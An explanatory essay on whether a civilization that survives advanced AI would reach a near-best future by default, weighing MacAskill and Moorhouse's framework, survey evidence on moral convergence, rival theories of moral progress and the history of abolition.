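# Would a surviving civilization reach one of the best futures by default?

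## What is being judged, and the ideas needed to judge it

People who study the long-term future usually separate two problems. The first is survival, or whether civilization gets through the coming decades without going extinct or permanently losing control to AI systems whose goals don't include its welfare. The second is quality, or whether a civilization that survives would reach a future close to the best it could have had, even if nobody made a special effort to bring it there.

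"By default" is the common shorthand for that last condition, and it means without a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome. People may still care how things turn out. They may argue about ethics, consult machines wiser than themselves, give money away, and strike bargains with neighbours whose values they dislike. The question is whether this ordinary conduct would be enough to reach one of the best futures.

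In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) explains how the answer affects what people should work on. If survival almost guarantees a near-best future, anyone who wants the future to go well should work on survival, because there is little else to gain. But if a surviving civilization would typically fail to achieve most of the value it could, improving the futures in which it survives may matter as much as ensuring survival, or more, though it is probably harder.

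### Where the question came from

The question took roughly its present form in Paul Christiano's 2013 blog post *Why might the future be good?*, which distinguished two reasons people gave for expecting a good future. The first is bargaining: self-interested people whose lives have moral value bargain with each other and so build a world that is good to live in. The second is altruism: some people have altruistic values and use their influence to make the world good on purpose. Someone who believes the bargaining story will care about efficient markets and competent governments, while someone who believes the altruism story will care more about what future people value and how much power the altruists among them have.

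Christiano thought that most of the future's value would come from deliberate altruism. Self-interest gives people little reason to create large new populations, or to make sure that the minds they create can enjoy anything, and by his values failing to do these things would be a great loss. He was still hopeful, because he expected people who care about the distant future to gain influence by saving more and planning further ahead. When a commenter pressed him, he put the chance that decent values would last through the transition to machine intelligence above 50% but below 90%.

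MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, took up the theme in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). In an interview that August with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he argued that some people pursue good things because they are good, while hardly anyone pursues bad things because they are bad. So it is easy to believe that people would deliberate for a long time and then build something close to the best world, and very hard to believe that everybody would gather to build the worst. This is a fair reason to expect the future to be better than nothing, but a poor reason to expect it to be near the best possible. MacAskill thought it very plausible that people would squander almost all the value within their reach.

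*Better Futures*, which the research organisation Forethought published in August 2025, is the first long attempt to work out whether a surviving civilization would reach one of the best futures by default. MacAskill wrote its two central essays with Fin Moorhouse. One is about how hard it is to reach a near-best future, and the other, *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), is about whether people would reach one anyway. The work left MacAskill somewhat more hopeful. He had put the expected value of the future, if civilization survives, below 1% of what it might be, and he now puts it at 5–10%.

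### Scoring a future

A percentage of that kind makes sense only on a defined scale. MacAskill and Moorhouse set extinction at 0 and a "best feasible future" at 1. Extinction means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. The best feasible future is much more modest than the best future anyone can imagine. If a very well-informed observer sampled ten thousand possible futures in proportion to their likelihood and ranked them from worst to best, the best feasible future would be at about the top, at the 99.99th percentile. Its value is called achievable value, and every other future is scored as a fraction of it.

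The fractions come from gambles. Take some future F, and compare having F for certain with a lottery that gives the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. Raise or lower p until the lottery and the certainty are equally good. The score of F is then p:

v(F) = p, where F for certain is exactly as good as a p chance of the best feasible future and a 1 − p chance of extinction.

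So a future scores below 0.5 exactly when a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than having that future for sure. Futures worse than extinction score below zero. The two authors define a "near-best" future, or "eutopia", as one with at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a "mostly-great" future as one with at least 50%. Most of the debate is about whether civilization would reach the 50% cut-off, and from here on "near-best" will mean any future that does. Value doesn't jump at that cut-off, and going from 10% to 20% is worth exactly as much as going from 45% to 55%.

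The method works only for moral views that can rank any two prospects and whose rankings obey the standard axioms of expected utility theory. This excludes views on which some futures cannot be compared. The method does not require consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its results. Someone can judge that a gamble with everyone's future is better than a sure thing and still think it wrong to take the gamble on other people's behalf.

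It also gives counterintuitive results. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time on an Earth restored to a natural paradise. These people are wonderfully happy and free to do nearly anything that harms no one else, they bargain instead of going to war, and there is very little animal suffering. Most people would surely choose this future over a coin flip between extinction and the best achievable future. But if the common-sense utopia captures less than half of achievable value, the coin flip is the better prospect. They admit that this is not intuitively obvious, but they accept it.

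The score measures only how far a future falls short of the best feasible one, so a low score doesn't mean that life in that future is bleak. A common-sense utopia might capture a tiny fraction of achievable value and still be better than the present world by a margin that no generation has ever experienced. Using the scale doesn't require knowing what the best feasible future looks like, and MacAskill advises assuming that people today have almost no idea.

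### A narrow target

Reaching a near-best future by default is difficult if the target is narrow, meaning that near-best futures are very rare (MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest under 1%) among the futures likely to follow survival when people try no harder than they do today to find and promote the best outcome. If instead almost any free, rich and peaceful civilization captured most achievable value, survival would be the only serious question. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the target is narrow mainly because a single mistake could destroy most of the value while leaving everyone content. A civilization might misjudge how many people there should be, how to treat digital minds, or what makes a life go well, without anyone in it noticing. In their toy model, the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average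 factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03, while the best future in a thousand reaches about 0.48. Three quarters of futures in the model therefore achieve no more than about 7% of what that best one does. Real value may not multiply in this way, and the choice of five factors is arbitrary, but the case is strong enough to make narrowness the working assumption from here on.

A narrow target can still be a likely one if something steers outcomes toward it. Forethought points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers were trying to build them. Only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for working wings, but flight evolved several times without anyone trying, because wings helped animals survive and breed. Without some such process, hitting a narrow target would be an extraordinary coincidence.

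The same essay compares civilization to a ship bound for a small, uninhabited island. The ship may arrive because its instruments work and the crew steers by them. It may be enough for a few of the crew to get there in smaller boats. Conceivably, none of the sailors cares about the island, and they reach it because they are paid to sail there.

Several forces might lead a surviving civilization to one of the best futures by default. People who reflect for long enough might come to agree on what is good. AI advisers might correct the factual errors and bad reasoning behind much moral disagreement, and find arguments that no human would have found. Groups that still disagree might trade, each giving up what it values little for what it values a lot, or jointly fund things they all value somewhat. People who pursue only their own good might also produce the general good, as butchers and bakers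 feed a town by earning a living. Competition over long periods might favour patient or altruistic people until they hold most of the resources.

### Motives, moral truth and appetite

These forces differ in how much they require of people's motives, and a distinction from philosophy helps explain how. Suppose two customers ask to speak to the manager of a shop. One has a complaint and wants whoever is in charge, so she wants the manager *de dicto*, under that description. The other is a friend of the manager and would lose interest on hearing that somebody else now has the job, so he wants the manager *de re*, that particular person. Moral motives can be of either kind. Someone who wants to help the poor, and believes this is the best thing to do, has a *de re* motive if they would carry on even if something else turned out to be better. Someone who promotes the good *de dicto* wants to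 do whatever is best, so they would change course on learning that something else is best, and they also have a reason to find out.

MacAskill notes that academic philosophers often criticize the *de dicto* motive as fetishistic, because they think a decent person cares about friends and strangers, not about an abstraction called the good. They may be right about good character. But if the target is so narrow that hardly anyone today is attached to the right particular things, people who never revise their attachments will reach a near-best future only by luck.

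Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone wants or thinks, and anti-realism is the view that there are none. Anti-realists can still care whether the future goes well by some standard. The usual standard is their idealised values, which are what they would value if they were fully informed and had reflected in a way they endorse. When an argument refers to the correct moral view, anti-realists can usually substitute their own idealised values and follow the same argument.

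Realists think the same standard applies to everybody, but on an anti-realist view each person may have a different one, so a future that is near-best by one person's idealised values may be nearly worthless by another's. Readers who find this dispute confused can instead ask, as Forethought suggests, what would happen under good conditions. Humans, aliens and AI systems might all end up with the same ethics despite starting from very different places, or only beings that started close together might, or not even they would.

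People also differ in how much they value additional resources. Their preferences are linear if doubling the resources always doubles the value, and diminishing if each further unit is worth less than the last. Most ordinary appetites diminish quickly. A second house, for example, adds less to a life than the first. Concern for others tends to diminish more slowly, since there is usually someone else to help. But linear preferences need not be altruistic, since a person might want ever more galaxies as collector's items, or ever more copies of himself living in bliss.

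Moral views differ in the same way, and the difference greatly affects how a future scores. Total utilitarians, who measure the value of a population by the sum of its wellbeing, have roughly linear values. Civilization could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on their view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. Someone for whom the moral value of each additional galaxy falls fast enough could be almost fully satisfied with that one galaxy.

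MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a ceiling on value makes the target wide only if it is a low ceiling on humanity's own contribution, and only if the bad is subtracted from the good before the ceiling is applied. If the ceiling instead applies to the value of the whole universe, which is probably vast and full of other civilizations, humanity changes the total so little that the view is linear in practice. They find the view that would make the target wide implausible, partly because a minute shift in the balance of good and bad could then lift a future from no better than extinction to near-best. Anyone who holds that view can be much less worried about nearly everything that follows.

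### The strongest form of the hope

The most optimistic answer would require what Forethought calls WAM-convergence, for widespread, accurate and motivational convergence: most people with power, who may include AI systems, come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. The convergence must be widespread because a few thinkers might find the truth while those in power ignore them. It must be accurate because everyone might agree on a view that is wrong. It must be motivational because everyone might agree on the truth and still do what they had always meant to do, which is why the motive has to be *de dicto*.

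A weaker hope is partial AM-convergence, in which only a minority comes to hold the correct moral view and act on it. Forethought puts the lower limit for this minority at about one person in a million, weighted by power. A group that small could achieve little on its own, so the hope depends on what it could get by bargaining with everyone else.

Both hypotheses assume reasonably good conditions, because lock-in, an early event or decision that permanently closes off some futures, could stop even a civilization whose members all wanted the right thing from achieving it. Even under good conditions, WAM-convergence is a remarkably strong claim. If people were drawn to the correct view that reliably, then even a global dictator, given time and good advice, should work out what was best, come to want it, and mostly bring it about. Moorhouse and MacAskill had not expected many people to accept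 this, but a surprising number of those who read their early drafts did.

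## Have moral views improved and converged so far?

The most familiar reason to expect WAM-convergence is history. Over the past two centuries, most of the world has turned against slavery, extended legal rights to women, and come to treat democracy as the normal form of government. It is natural to expect these trends to continue.

This argument combines several claims that need to be checked separately. Average opinion at two dates can show whether views changed in a common direction. To tell whether views also moved closer together, we need to know how the gaps between people or between countries changed. Surveys alone cannot establish that views moved towards what is right, because that also requires a moral standard.

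*Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) reports how justifiable people in different countries consider homosexuality, on a scale from 0 to 1. Between 2000 and 2020, the average rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both populations became more accepting, but the gap between them grew by half. People who think homosexuality is wrong will disagree with those who don't about whether either population's views improved.

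### Did views change in a common direction?

Most of the evidence comes from the World Values Survey, a series of national surveys that began in 1981. Its *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) places countries on two dimensions. The first, from traditional to secular-rational values, measures how large a part religious doctrine plays in a society. The second, from survival to self-expression values, measures how freely people plan their lives, independently of obligations to kin. As populations become richer, better educated and longer-lived, and have fewer children, later generations tend to become more secular and more self-expressive. But countries' positions relative to one another have changed little.

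Polling outside that project shows a similar trend, with exceptions. Pew Research Center's *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely to View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026) compares answers to the same moral questions from 2013 and 2025 in 22 countries. In half of them, a smaller share of adults now calls divorce morally wrong. The share fell from 59% to 30% in Kenya but rose from 53% to 65% in India, mostly because Indian women became more disapproving. Disapproval of homosexuality and abortion also fell in several countries, while opinion on gambling, contraception and extramarital affairs followed no clear pattern.

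*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) is the widest test, covering 33 moral issues in 94 societies. It pooled decades of survey data to estimate how fast and in which direction opinion on each issue was moving worldwide. Opinion tended to move towards whichever side people could better defend by appealing to harm, fairness or liberty. These arguments had a stronger effect in societies that rely on them more.

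Everyday manners have moved much less. Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, asked people how appropriate it is to sing, argue or eat, among other things, in settings such as a library, a bus or a funeral, and compared answers from 22 societies with answers from about twenty years earlier. Overall, norms had become more permissive by only about 0.03 points on a six-point scale, but the small changes were very consistent. Crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies, while arguing and flirting became less acceptable in more than four-fifths of them. The exact figures deserve little weight because the samples were not representative, and more than half of the new participants were students.

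Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that moral opinion has moved in a common direction in recent decades, with exceptions such as India on divorce.

### Did they move closer together?

Jackson and Medvedev tested whether values have converged across countries and found that they have diverged. They used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries, collected between 1981 and 2022, to the 40 questions about values that interviewers asked in all seven rounds of the World Values Survey. For each question they measured how widely the national averages were spread, and for each country they measured how far its averages were from the global median. Both measures rose over time.

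The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions. It grew most on questions about tolerance and personal freedom, rising by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia, and 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Sometimes countries moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%. More often, rich Western countries changed quickly and others slowly or not at all. But neighbouring countries became more alike.

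The average effect is small. Across all the questions, the standardised effect of time was 0.17 on the spread between countries and 0.05 on a country's distance from the median, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The result also holds among the 18 countries that took part in at least five rounds, so it isn't just a product of later rounds including a more varied set of countries. But the divergence has slowed. In a fixed group of 33 countries, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, and no further apart in the 2010s. Forethought cites the study but cautions that the answer depends on which values researchers choose and how much weight they give to each, which is true of all such work.

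Newer research adds less confirmation than it might seem to. Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, argues that wealth lets people act on values they already had, so differences grow. His worldwide evidence is the same as Jackson and Medvedev's, and his new evidence comes from Chinese census records. He compares provinces that historically farmed rice, which required neighbours to cooperate closely, with provinces that grew wheat. The correlation between rice farming and signs of collectivism, such as three generations sharing a home, rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020. With only about thirty provinces, that rise could easily be due to chance.

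Societies can move in the same direction while the gap between them widens. This would happen if the societies that respond most to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty also started ahead, as Strimling and colleagues' theory predicts. The gap might then close once the leaders had nowhere further to go. The recent slowdown is consistent with an early stage of that process, but it is equally consistent with countries settling onto what the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who founded the World Values Survey, called "parallel trajectories", in which the gap never closes. Forty years of data can't distinguish these possibilities.

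National averages are also a poor guide to how much people agree. Jackson and Medvedev found no general trend in disagreement within countries. Rigoli (2025), in *Modernization and Ideological Polarization on a Global Scale*, found that people in poor countries disagree more about economics, gender equality and immigration, while people in rich countries disagree more about abortion and divorce. Most people in poor countries hold a conservative view of abortion and divorce, whereas people in rich countries are split, so growing richer seems to end the old consensus on these two issues without creating a new one.

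Moral views still differ greatly between countries. In 2025, Pew Research Center found that 5% of Swedes and 93% of Indonesians considered abortion morally unacceptable. For homosexuality, the figures ranged from 5% in Germany and Sweden to 96% in Nigeria. Recent history therefore gives little support to the "widespread" part of WAM-convergence. Even if people fully agreed on all 40 survey questions, they could still disagree about issues interviewers have never asked about, such as population size and the treatment of digital minds.

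### The circularity problem

Even if moral views had converged, it would be hard to say whether they had improved. Forethought points out that modern people got their values from the same process they are assessing, so it is no surprise that they approve of where it led. If history had made the world more authoritarian or more devout, the people living in that world would also believe it had progressed. Forethought illustrates this with an image from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which friends standing at different points along a beach at sunset each see the line of light on the water pointing straight at them.

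The World Values Survey's announcement of its 2023 map calls the shift in values an "emancipatory moral progression". But the survey recorded only people's answers, and a devout respondent might describe the same shift as the loss of faith and family duty.

This shows that modern people's approval of modern values is very weak evidence that those values are right, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. To judge a moral change better, we need a standard that people on both sides of it could have accepted. One good sign of such a standard is that present-day values or practices sometimes fail it.

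Consistency is the least controversial candidate for a test of moral improvement, since hardly anyone defends contradicting themselves. Slaveholders in the early United States professed that all men are created equal, and abolitionists pointed out the contradiction. But people can resolve a contradiction by giving up either side of it, and some later defenders of slavery did so by openly rejecting equality, so even a tyrant's views can pass this test if they are consistent.

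Factual knowledge gives a better basis for judging whether moral views have improved, because it requires only the facts and the values people already held, not modern values. Many defences of the old order rested on claims that evidence could refute, such as the claim that women were incapable of advanced study. Anyone in any century who kept women out of universities for that reason had grounds to stop by their own values.

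The opinions of educated people may not show where better information leads. White and Muthukrishna (2026), in *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries*, studied nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries and found that people with more education hold values closer to those of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies. They found no such pattern for income. This could be because people adopt better values as they learn more, but Michael Muthukrishna offers a different explanation in LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026): schools transmit a culture along with knowledge, and school systems everywhere still reflect their Western origins. His explanation seems at least as likely, because individualism and a low regard for conformity are not facts that a student could discover. The factual test therefore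 works only in cases where someone can identify the false belief and show that the moral view depended on it.

A third possible standard for moral improvement is the removal of known biases, of which self-interest is the clearest. Slave owners profited from the belief that slavery was just, and men gained from the belief that women should obey them. People who enjoy cheap meat likewise have a motive to believe that chickens don't matter, so this standard can also count against some present views.

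It helps less where people disagree about what counts as a bias. Moral psychologists commonly distinguish concerns about harm, fairness and liberty from concerns about loyalty, authority and purity. In the simplified account that Strimling and colleagues use, conservatives respond to both sets and liberals only to the first. Dismissing disgust, or partiality towards one's own group, as a bias assumes the liberal view without arguing for it.

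So the case for moral progress is only partly circular. Using only facts, consistency and freedom from self-interest as tests, one can make a strong case that abolishing slavery and raising the status of women were improvements. But these tests give little reason to judge the broad drift towards individualism as better or worse, and that drift makes up much of the change that surveys have recorded.

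### Gains and losses by one standard

No standard for weighing gains and losses is entirely neutral, so we should state ours. We count a change as a gain if it reduces severe suffering or the domination of some beings by others, whoever the victims are. For now, we give no weight to creating additional happy lives.

The moral gains since 1800 are large. Slavery was then legal in much of the world, and today no government openly defends it, though forced labour continues illegally. Hardly any women could vote in 1800, and under English law a wife owned almost nothing in her own name. Democracy is also a gain to the extent that it protects people from their rulers. Forethought notes that most undemocratic governments now pretend to be democratic, which would have seemed bizarre two hundred years ago. This is better evidence of a change in what rulers feel obliged to say than in how they rule.

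Forethought lists the huge rise in incarceration among the losses. This is disputable even by the chosen standard, because prison also prevents some crimes, whose victims suffer too, and in many places it replaced flogging and hanging. A fair judgment would require knowing how much of the increase prevented any harm.

Factory farming is harder to explain away. It did not exist in 1900. By 2025, factory farms were sending more than 70 billion land animals a year to slaughter, roughly nine for every person alive, and people were killing some 200 million chickens a day. Someone who gave the suffering and death of one such animal a thousandth of the weight of a person's would still count the harm as equivalent to the suffering and death of 70 million people every year. Someone who is sure that chickens feel nothing, or that their pain has no moral importance, would count almost no harm and see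 mostly gains. Whether the overall change has been good or bad may therefore depend on a question about animal minds that most people have never considered carefully.

The case also bears on how much moral progress a near-best future would require. What appears to be a single moral error grew enormously during the century in which women's rights and democracy spread, and most of the people responsible live comfortably with it. If the target is as narrow as MacAskill and Moorhouse think, improvement on many other issues is only modest reassurance.

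A total utilitarian would add a loss that most people would never think of, which is that families are much smaller than they were two hundred years ago. According to Forethought, the United States would now have more than a billion inhabitants if its fertility rate had not fallen below four children per woman in the late nineteenth century. On the total view, the happiness those additional people would have had is lost value, and so is whatever their scientists would have discovered for everyone else.

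Many others would reject this entry. On one common view, an act can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist are not deprived of anything. Those who care about average wellbeing would ask whether the larger population would have been happier on average, which is far from obvious. And anyone who counts women's freedom as a gain will notice that smaller families partly result from it, since many women chose to have fewer children once they could.

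Even total utilitarians can't be sure whether the net effect is good or bad. They would have to subtract the suffering of the animals that another 650 million or more Americans would have eaten. They also care about very long-run effects, which could outweigh everything else and which Forethought concedes are extremely hard to assess.

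## Would the causes of past moral progress keep working?

Suppose the moral gains of the past two centuries, such as the end of legal slavery and the rise in women's status, were real. They are a reason to expect further gains only if their causes will still operate after advanced AI arrives. Similarly, a company's past profits are a poor guide to its future profits if they depended on a patent that will soon expire.

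If AI systems can do nearly every job better and more cheaply than people, human labour will have little economic value. Forethought argues that several plausible causes of past moral progress would then stop working. Whether they would depends on what caused that progress, which philosophers and historians disagree about.

### Growing insight

The most hopeful explanation of past moral progress is that people have been discovering moral truths. The philosopher Michael Huemer defends it in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016). He defines liberalism broadly, as recognising the moral equality of persons, respecting individual dignity, and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. He points out that most of the world has moved in this direction over the past few centuries on slavery, torture, war, women's suffrage, colonial rule and democracy. Historians can explain each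 change separately (Abraham Lincoln, for example, freed slaves partly to help win a war), but Huemer argues that it would then be a remarkable coincidence that all the changes fit one coherent outlook. Genetic evolution is far too slow to explain them. He adds that liberal views don't look like products of bias, since both evolution and culture tend to make people favour their own group, and liberals reject that favouritism.

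If Huemer is right, progress should continue when labour loses its value, because people's ability to recognise moral truths doesn't depend on their wages. This makes his explanation especially important for WAM-convergence. But all his examples concern how people treat other people, so they provide no trend to extrapolate to questions about population size or digital minds. His argument also depends on the trend having no other good explanation.

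### Self-interest, prosperity and empathy

The philosopher Nathan Cofnas offers a rival explanation in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (2020). He argues that most people have always disliked being bullied, and that liberal norms spread when most people gained the power to resist. In every nomadic foraging society that anthropologists have observed, men refuse to take orders from other men, and everyone shares the meat of large animals. Cofnas infers that our ancestors lived this way for a couple of hundred thousand years. Farming then supported much larger populations, which needed hierarchies to function, and their armies destroyed or absorbed the foragers. On this account, modern liberalism is partly a return to the way foragers lived.

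This explains only why people demand good treatment for themselves. Cofnas gives three reasons why they extended it to others in their society. First, people tend to feel empathy for those they live among unless fear or hatred suppresses it. Second, he thinks successful revolts inspire imitators. For example, in 1780 an enslaved woman named Bett heard a public reading of the Massachusetts constitution, which declared all men free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Third, richer states are better at preventing violence, and people who rarely see violence become more sensitive to it.

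None of this requires anyone to detect a moral truth. Cofnas asks why the American revolutionaries, if they had recognised a truth about equality, didn't apply it to their slaves. He also attributes falling murder rates more to better policing than to better values. The American rate has halved since the 1990s, but nobody thinks Americans were more tolerant of murder before then.

If Cofnas's explanation is right, prosperity and good policing could keep people gentle even when labour loses its value. But ordinary people would lose much of their power, which came from rulers needing them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Strikers have no leverage if machines can do their jobs, and rebels would have little chance against an automated army. Cofnas finds that liberalisation was already slow wherever rulers had armies and police forces. Those in power might still treat others well out of empathy,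 but fewer people would be able to insist on it.

In *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism* (2021), the philosopher Marcus Arvan accepts the outline of this history but disputes the claim that self-interest has nothing to do with moral truth. He concedes that Cofnas defeats Huemer's argument for moral truths that don't depend on what anyone wants. But a tradition from Thomas Hobbes to David Gauthier holds that moral truths are truths about what people have reason to do, given their own ends. Gauthier argued that rational people competing for scarce goods should expect others to accept only fair terms of cooperation. If so, people who pursue their long-term interests may also be finding moral truths. Arvan adds that liberal values also serve oppressors' long-term interests, because the oppressed tend to revolt.

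Arvan's reply may vindicate past progress, but it makes future progress look less secure. Oppressors who no longer need to fear a revolt lose one of their main reasons for restraint. People might then stop converging on liberal values, or, on Arvan's view of morality, the powerful might no longer be obliged to hold them. He admits that some kings and slaveholders benefit from oppression all their lives, and that this calls into question whether moral norms apply to everyone. Sympathy could still give the powerful a reason for restraint, since Arvan counts it among people's ends, but how much restraint would depend on how far their sympathy extends.

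### Safety, conformity and accident

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give more weight to safety. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they argue that humans evolved to respond flexibly to strangers, who could bring our distant ancestors disease, violence and competition for food, or trade and mates. People who see signs of danger restrict their moral concern to their own group, and people who feel safe are more willing to extend it. On their account, inclusive morality is a luxury good, likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions.

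In *Buchanan & Powell, 'The Evolution of Moral Progress'*, Brownstein and Kelly (2019) judge this arguably the most persuasive naturalistic theory of moral progress so far, but it doesn't cover every case. As Cofnas objects, men oppressed women because women had less power and men could ignore their wishes, not because men saw them as a dangerous outgroup. Huemer, discussing a similar hypothesis, notes that aristocrats did much of the oppressing even though they were among the safest and richest people of their time. Safety seems to make moral progress possible without being enough to produce it.

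The abundance that AI could create would therefore help if people shared in it and felt secure. But Buchanan and Powell warn that gains in inclusion can erode if harsh conditions return, or if enough people merely believe they have. People who had lost their livelihoods, or who feared a rival country's AI systems, might feel threatened despite the abundance.

People also adopt moral views under pressure. In 1890, after long conflict with the US government over polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a divine revelation against it, and today most Mormons disapprove of the practice. Forethought cites this and Germany's and Japan's embrace of democracy after the Second World War as examples of outward conformity turning into real belief. Trade creates similar pressure, because it is easier to do business with people who find your values acceptable. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster,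 whose view Cofnas discusses, thinks a global economy naturally leads societies towards a shared outlook, and that this outlook is now liberal partly by accident.

If conformity caused past moral progress, the effect of AI depends on how it changes who depends on whom. Countries that could make everything they wanted for themselves would have less reason to care what foreigners thought, and their values might drift apart. A single dominant country or company could impose its values more thoroughly than any empire has. Neither situation would tend to favor true moral views.

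Accident could also have played a much larger part. Forethought suggests that modern values might be less individualistic if the Industrial Revolution had happened in China, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. If the spread of liberalism was a single large trend whose direction was due to chance, it is almost no evidence about the direction of the next one.

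Huemer and Cofnas reject this idea because the trend has lasted so long and appeared in so many societies. But if many of those societies copied a few powerful ones or gave in to their pressure, there are far fewer independent cases than countries. The history of abolition illustrates this problem.

### The abolition of slavery

Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, and in 1833 Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that abolition could easily not have happened. Enslaved people had resisted throughout history, so he thinks their resistance cannot explain why an abolitionist campaign succeeded in Britain in the early 1800s and in no earlier slave society. He partly credits a small group of Quakers, members of a pacifist Christian movement, and above all the eccentric campaigner Benjamin Lay. If abolition depended on such unusual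 people, slavery might still be legal and common today without them.

MacAskill relied heavily on Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian at Columbia University. Brown told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that nobody can know what would have happened without the abolitionists, but that he thinks abolition was very unlikely. Slavery was the norm for most of history and extremely profitable in the Atlantic world. Brown knows of no slaveholding society that simply decided to give up slavery.

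Moral objections to slavery long predated any movement to abolish it everywhere. Late Roman and early medieval legal writers had called slavery contrary to nature, and the idea of natural rights was centuries old before such a movement began. By the late seventeenth century, some Quakers in the American colonies were arguing that slaveholding violated their commitments to peace, simplicity and humility. Other churches might have silenced them, but Quakers had no priesthood with the authority to do so. In the 1760s and 1770s, worried that they had grown less devout than their grandparents, Quakers began to expel members who owned slaves.

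Location also mattered. These Quakers lived mostly in and around Pennsylvania, where slaves made up perhaps 5 or 10% of the population and people could question slavery without threatening the whole social order. In Barbados, a sugar colony built on slave labour, Quaker dissenters failed. Even in London, wealthy Quakers who were willing to condemn slaveholding refused at first to lobby Parliament against it.

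According to Brown, a political quarrel brought the issue to a wider public. American colonists resisting Parliament's laws claimed natural rights, and the Quaker pamphleteer Anthony Benezet asked why enslaved Africans did not have them too. British writers called the colonists hypocrites, and the colonists answered that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side was proposing to free anyone, but by blaming each other they encouraged people to see slavery as a choice for which someone was responsible, so opposing it became a sign of virtue. According to the notes for *Moral Capital*, a Revolution 250 Podcast interview with Brown, abolition gave Britons a way to restore their moral standing after the American Revolution.

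This history is a problem for Huemer's view. The moral insight had been available for centuries, but it became a movement only when it was useful to people with other aims. Brown thinks people usually behave this way, and he includes himself, since he eats a lot of meat while believing that doing so is ethically indefensible. Huemer can answer that slavery is now illegal in every country, and that such a widespread change is hard to attribute to one eighteenth-century quarrel. But Britain pressed many other countries to give up slave trading and slavery, so worldwide abolition partly followed from a single event.

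Brown's evidence shows more clearly that the details of abolition were contingent than that the outcome was. Brown himself says that without the Quakers, the campaign might have been led by Methodists and other evangelicals, who resented planters for keeping slaves from hearing the gospel. Over several more centuries, some other group might have achieved abolition.

Other historians have given economics a larger role. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery as its sugar colonies declined and its industry grew. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave colonies were still thriving when Parliament banned the trade, and Brown also stresses how much money there was to lose. Huemer objects that the economics of slavery can't explain why the same societies also gave up torture and let women vote. Still, if people tend to abandon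 forms of exploitation that stop being profitable, they would lose one of the main motives for enslaving human beings once human labour was no longer valuable. This would not protect digital minds, because they would be doing the profitable work instead.

The philosopher Eric Schliesser thinks MacAskill left out most of what ended slavery. In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022), he complains that revolution, war and the buying-off of slaveowners hardly appear in MacAskill's story of moral change. MacAskill praises the Quaker Benjamin Lay but never mentions Lincoln or Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti. Schliesser also thinks MacAskill neglects the many cultures that did without slavery, and non-Quaker critics of it such as Adam Smith.

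MacAskill acknowledged that a full account would cover resistance by enslaved people, but set it aside because it was not surprising. Leaving it out is reasonable for finding out what was special about Britain but bad for finding out what ended slavery, because a cause can be common and still be essential. In Haiti, enslaved people overthrew the richest slave colony in the Americas. In Jamaica, tens of thousands rebelled in 1831, less than two years before Parliament voted for emancipation. Parliament then paid slaveowners £20 million in compensation. In the United States, emancipation took a civil war.

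A small group with unusual moral views probably mattered a great deal, but so did political advantage, money and force. People who could fight for their own freedom helped win it.

### Those who cannot protest

Much other progress depended on the people it benefited. Women campaigned for the vote, Black Americans led the civil rights movement, and colonised peoples brought down empires. Cofnas quotes the philosopher Peter Railton, who predicted in 1986 that societies would tend over time to take account of any group "capable of some degree of mobilization".

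This suggests a serious gap where those affected can't or won't protest. Forethought points out that chickens can't organise or go on strike, however badly people treat them. People who do not yet exist can't complain if nobody creates them, though on many views of population ethics that would be a real loss. Engineers might design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude, though their situation might still be bad. In his summary of the essay, MacAskill imagines digital beings trained to endorse their situation whatever it is like.

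But some groups have gained protection without demanding it. Cofnas notes that people throughout the world have become more concerned about animal welfare, although animals cannot campaign for it. The British Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, eleven years before it voted to end slavery. The European Union's ban on barren battery cages for laying hens took full effect in 2012. Young children did not lead the campaigns that took them out of mines and factories. Many of the Britons who petitioned against slavery had never met a slave and had nothing to gain from ending it.

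These cases show that moral progress can happen when the wronged group can't speak for itself, but that it is much harder. Factory farming spread in the same era as animal welfare laws. Most of these laws forbid particular cruelties but leave the industry in place, and animals can't strike or rebel to make themselves harder to ignore.

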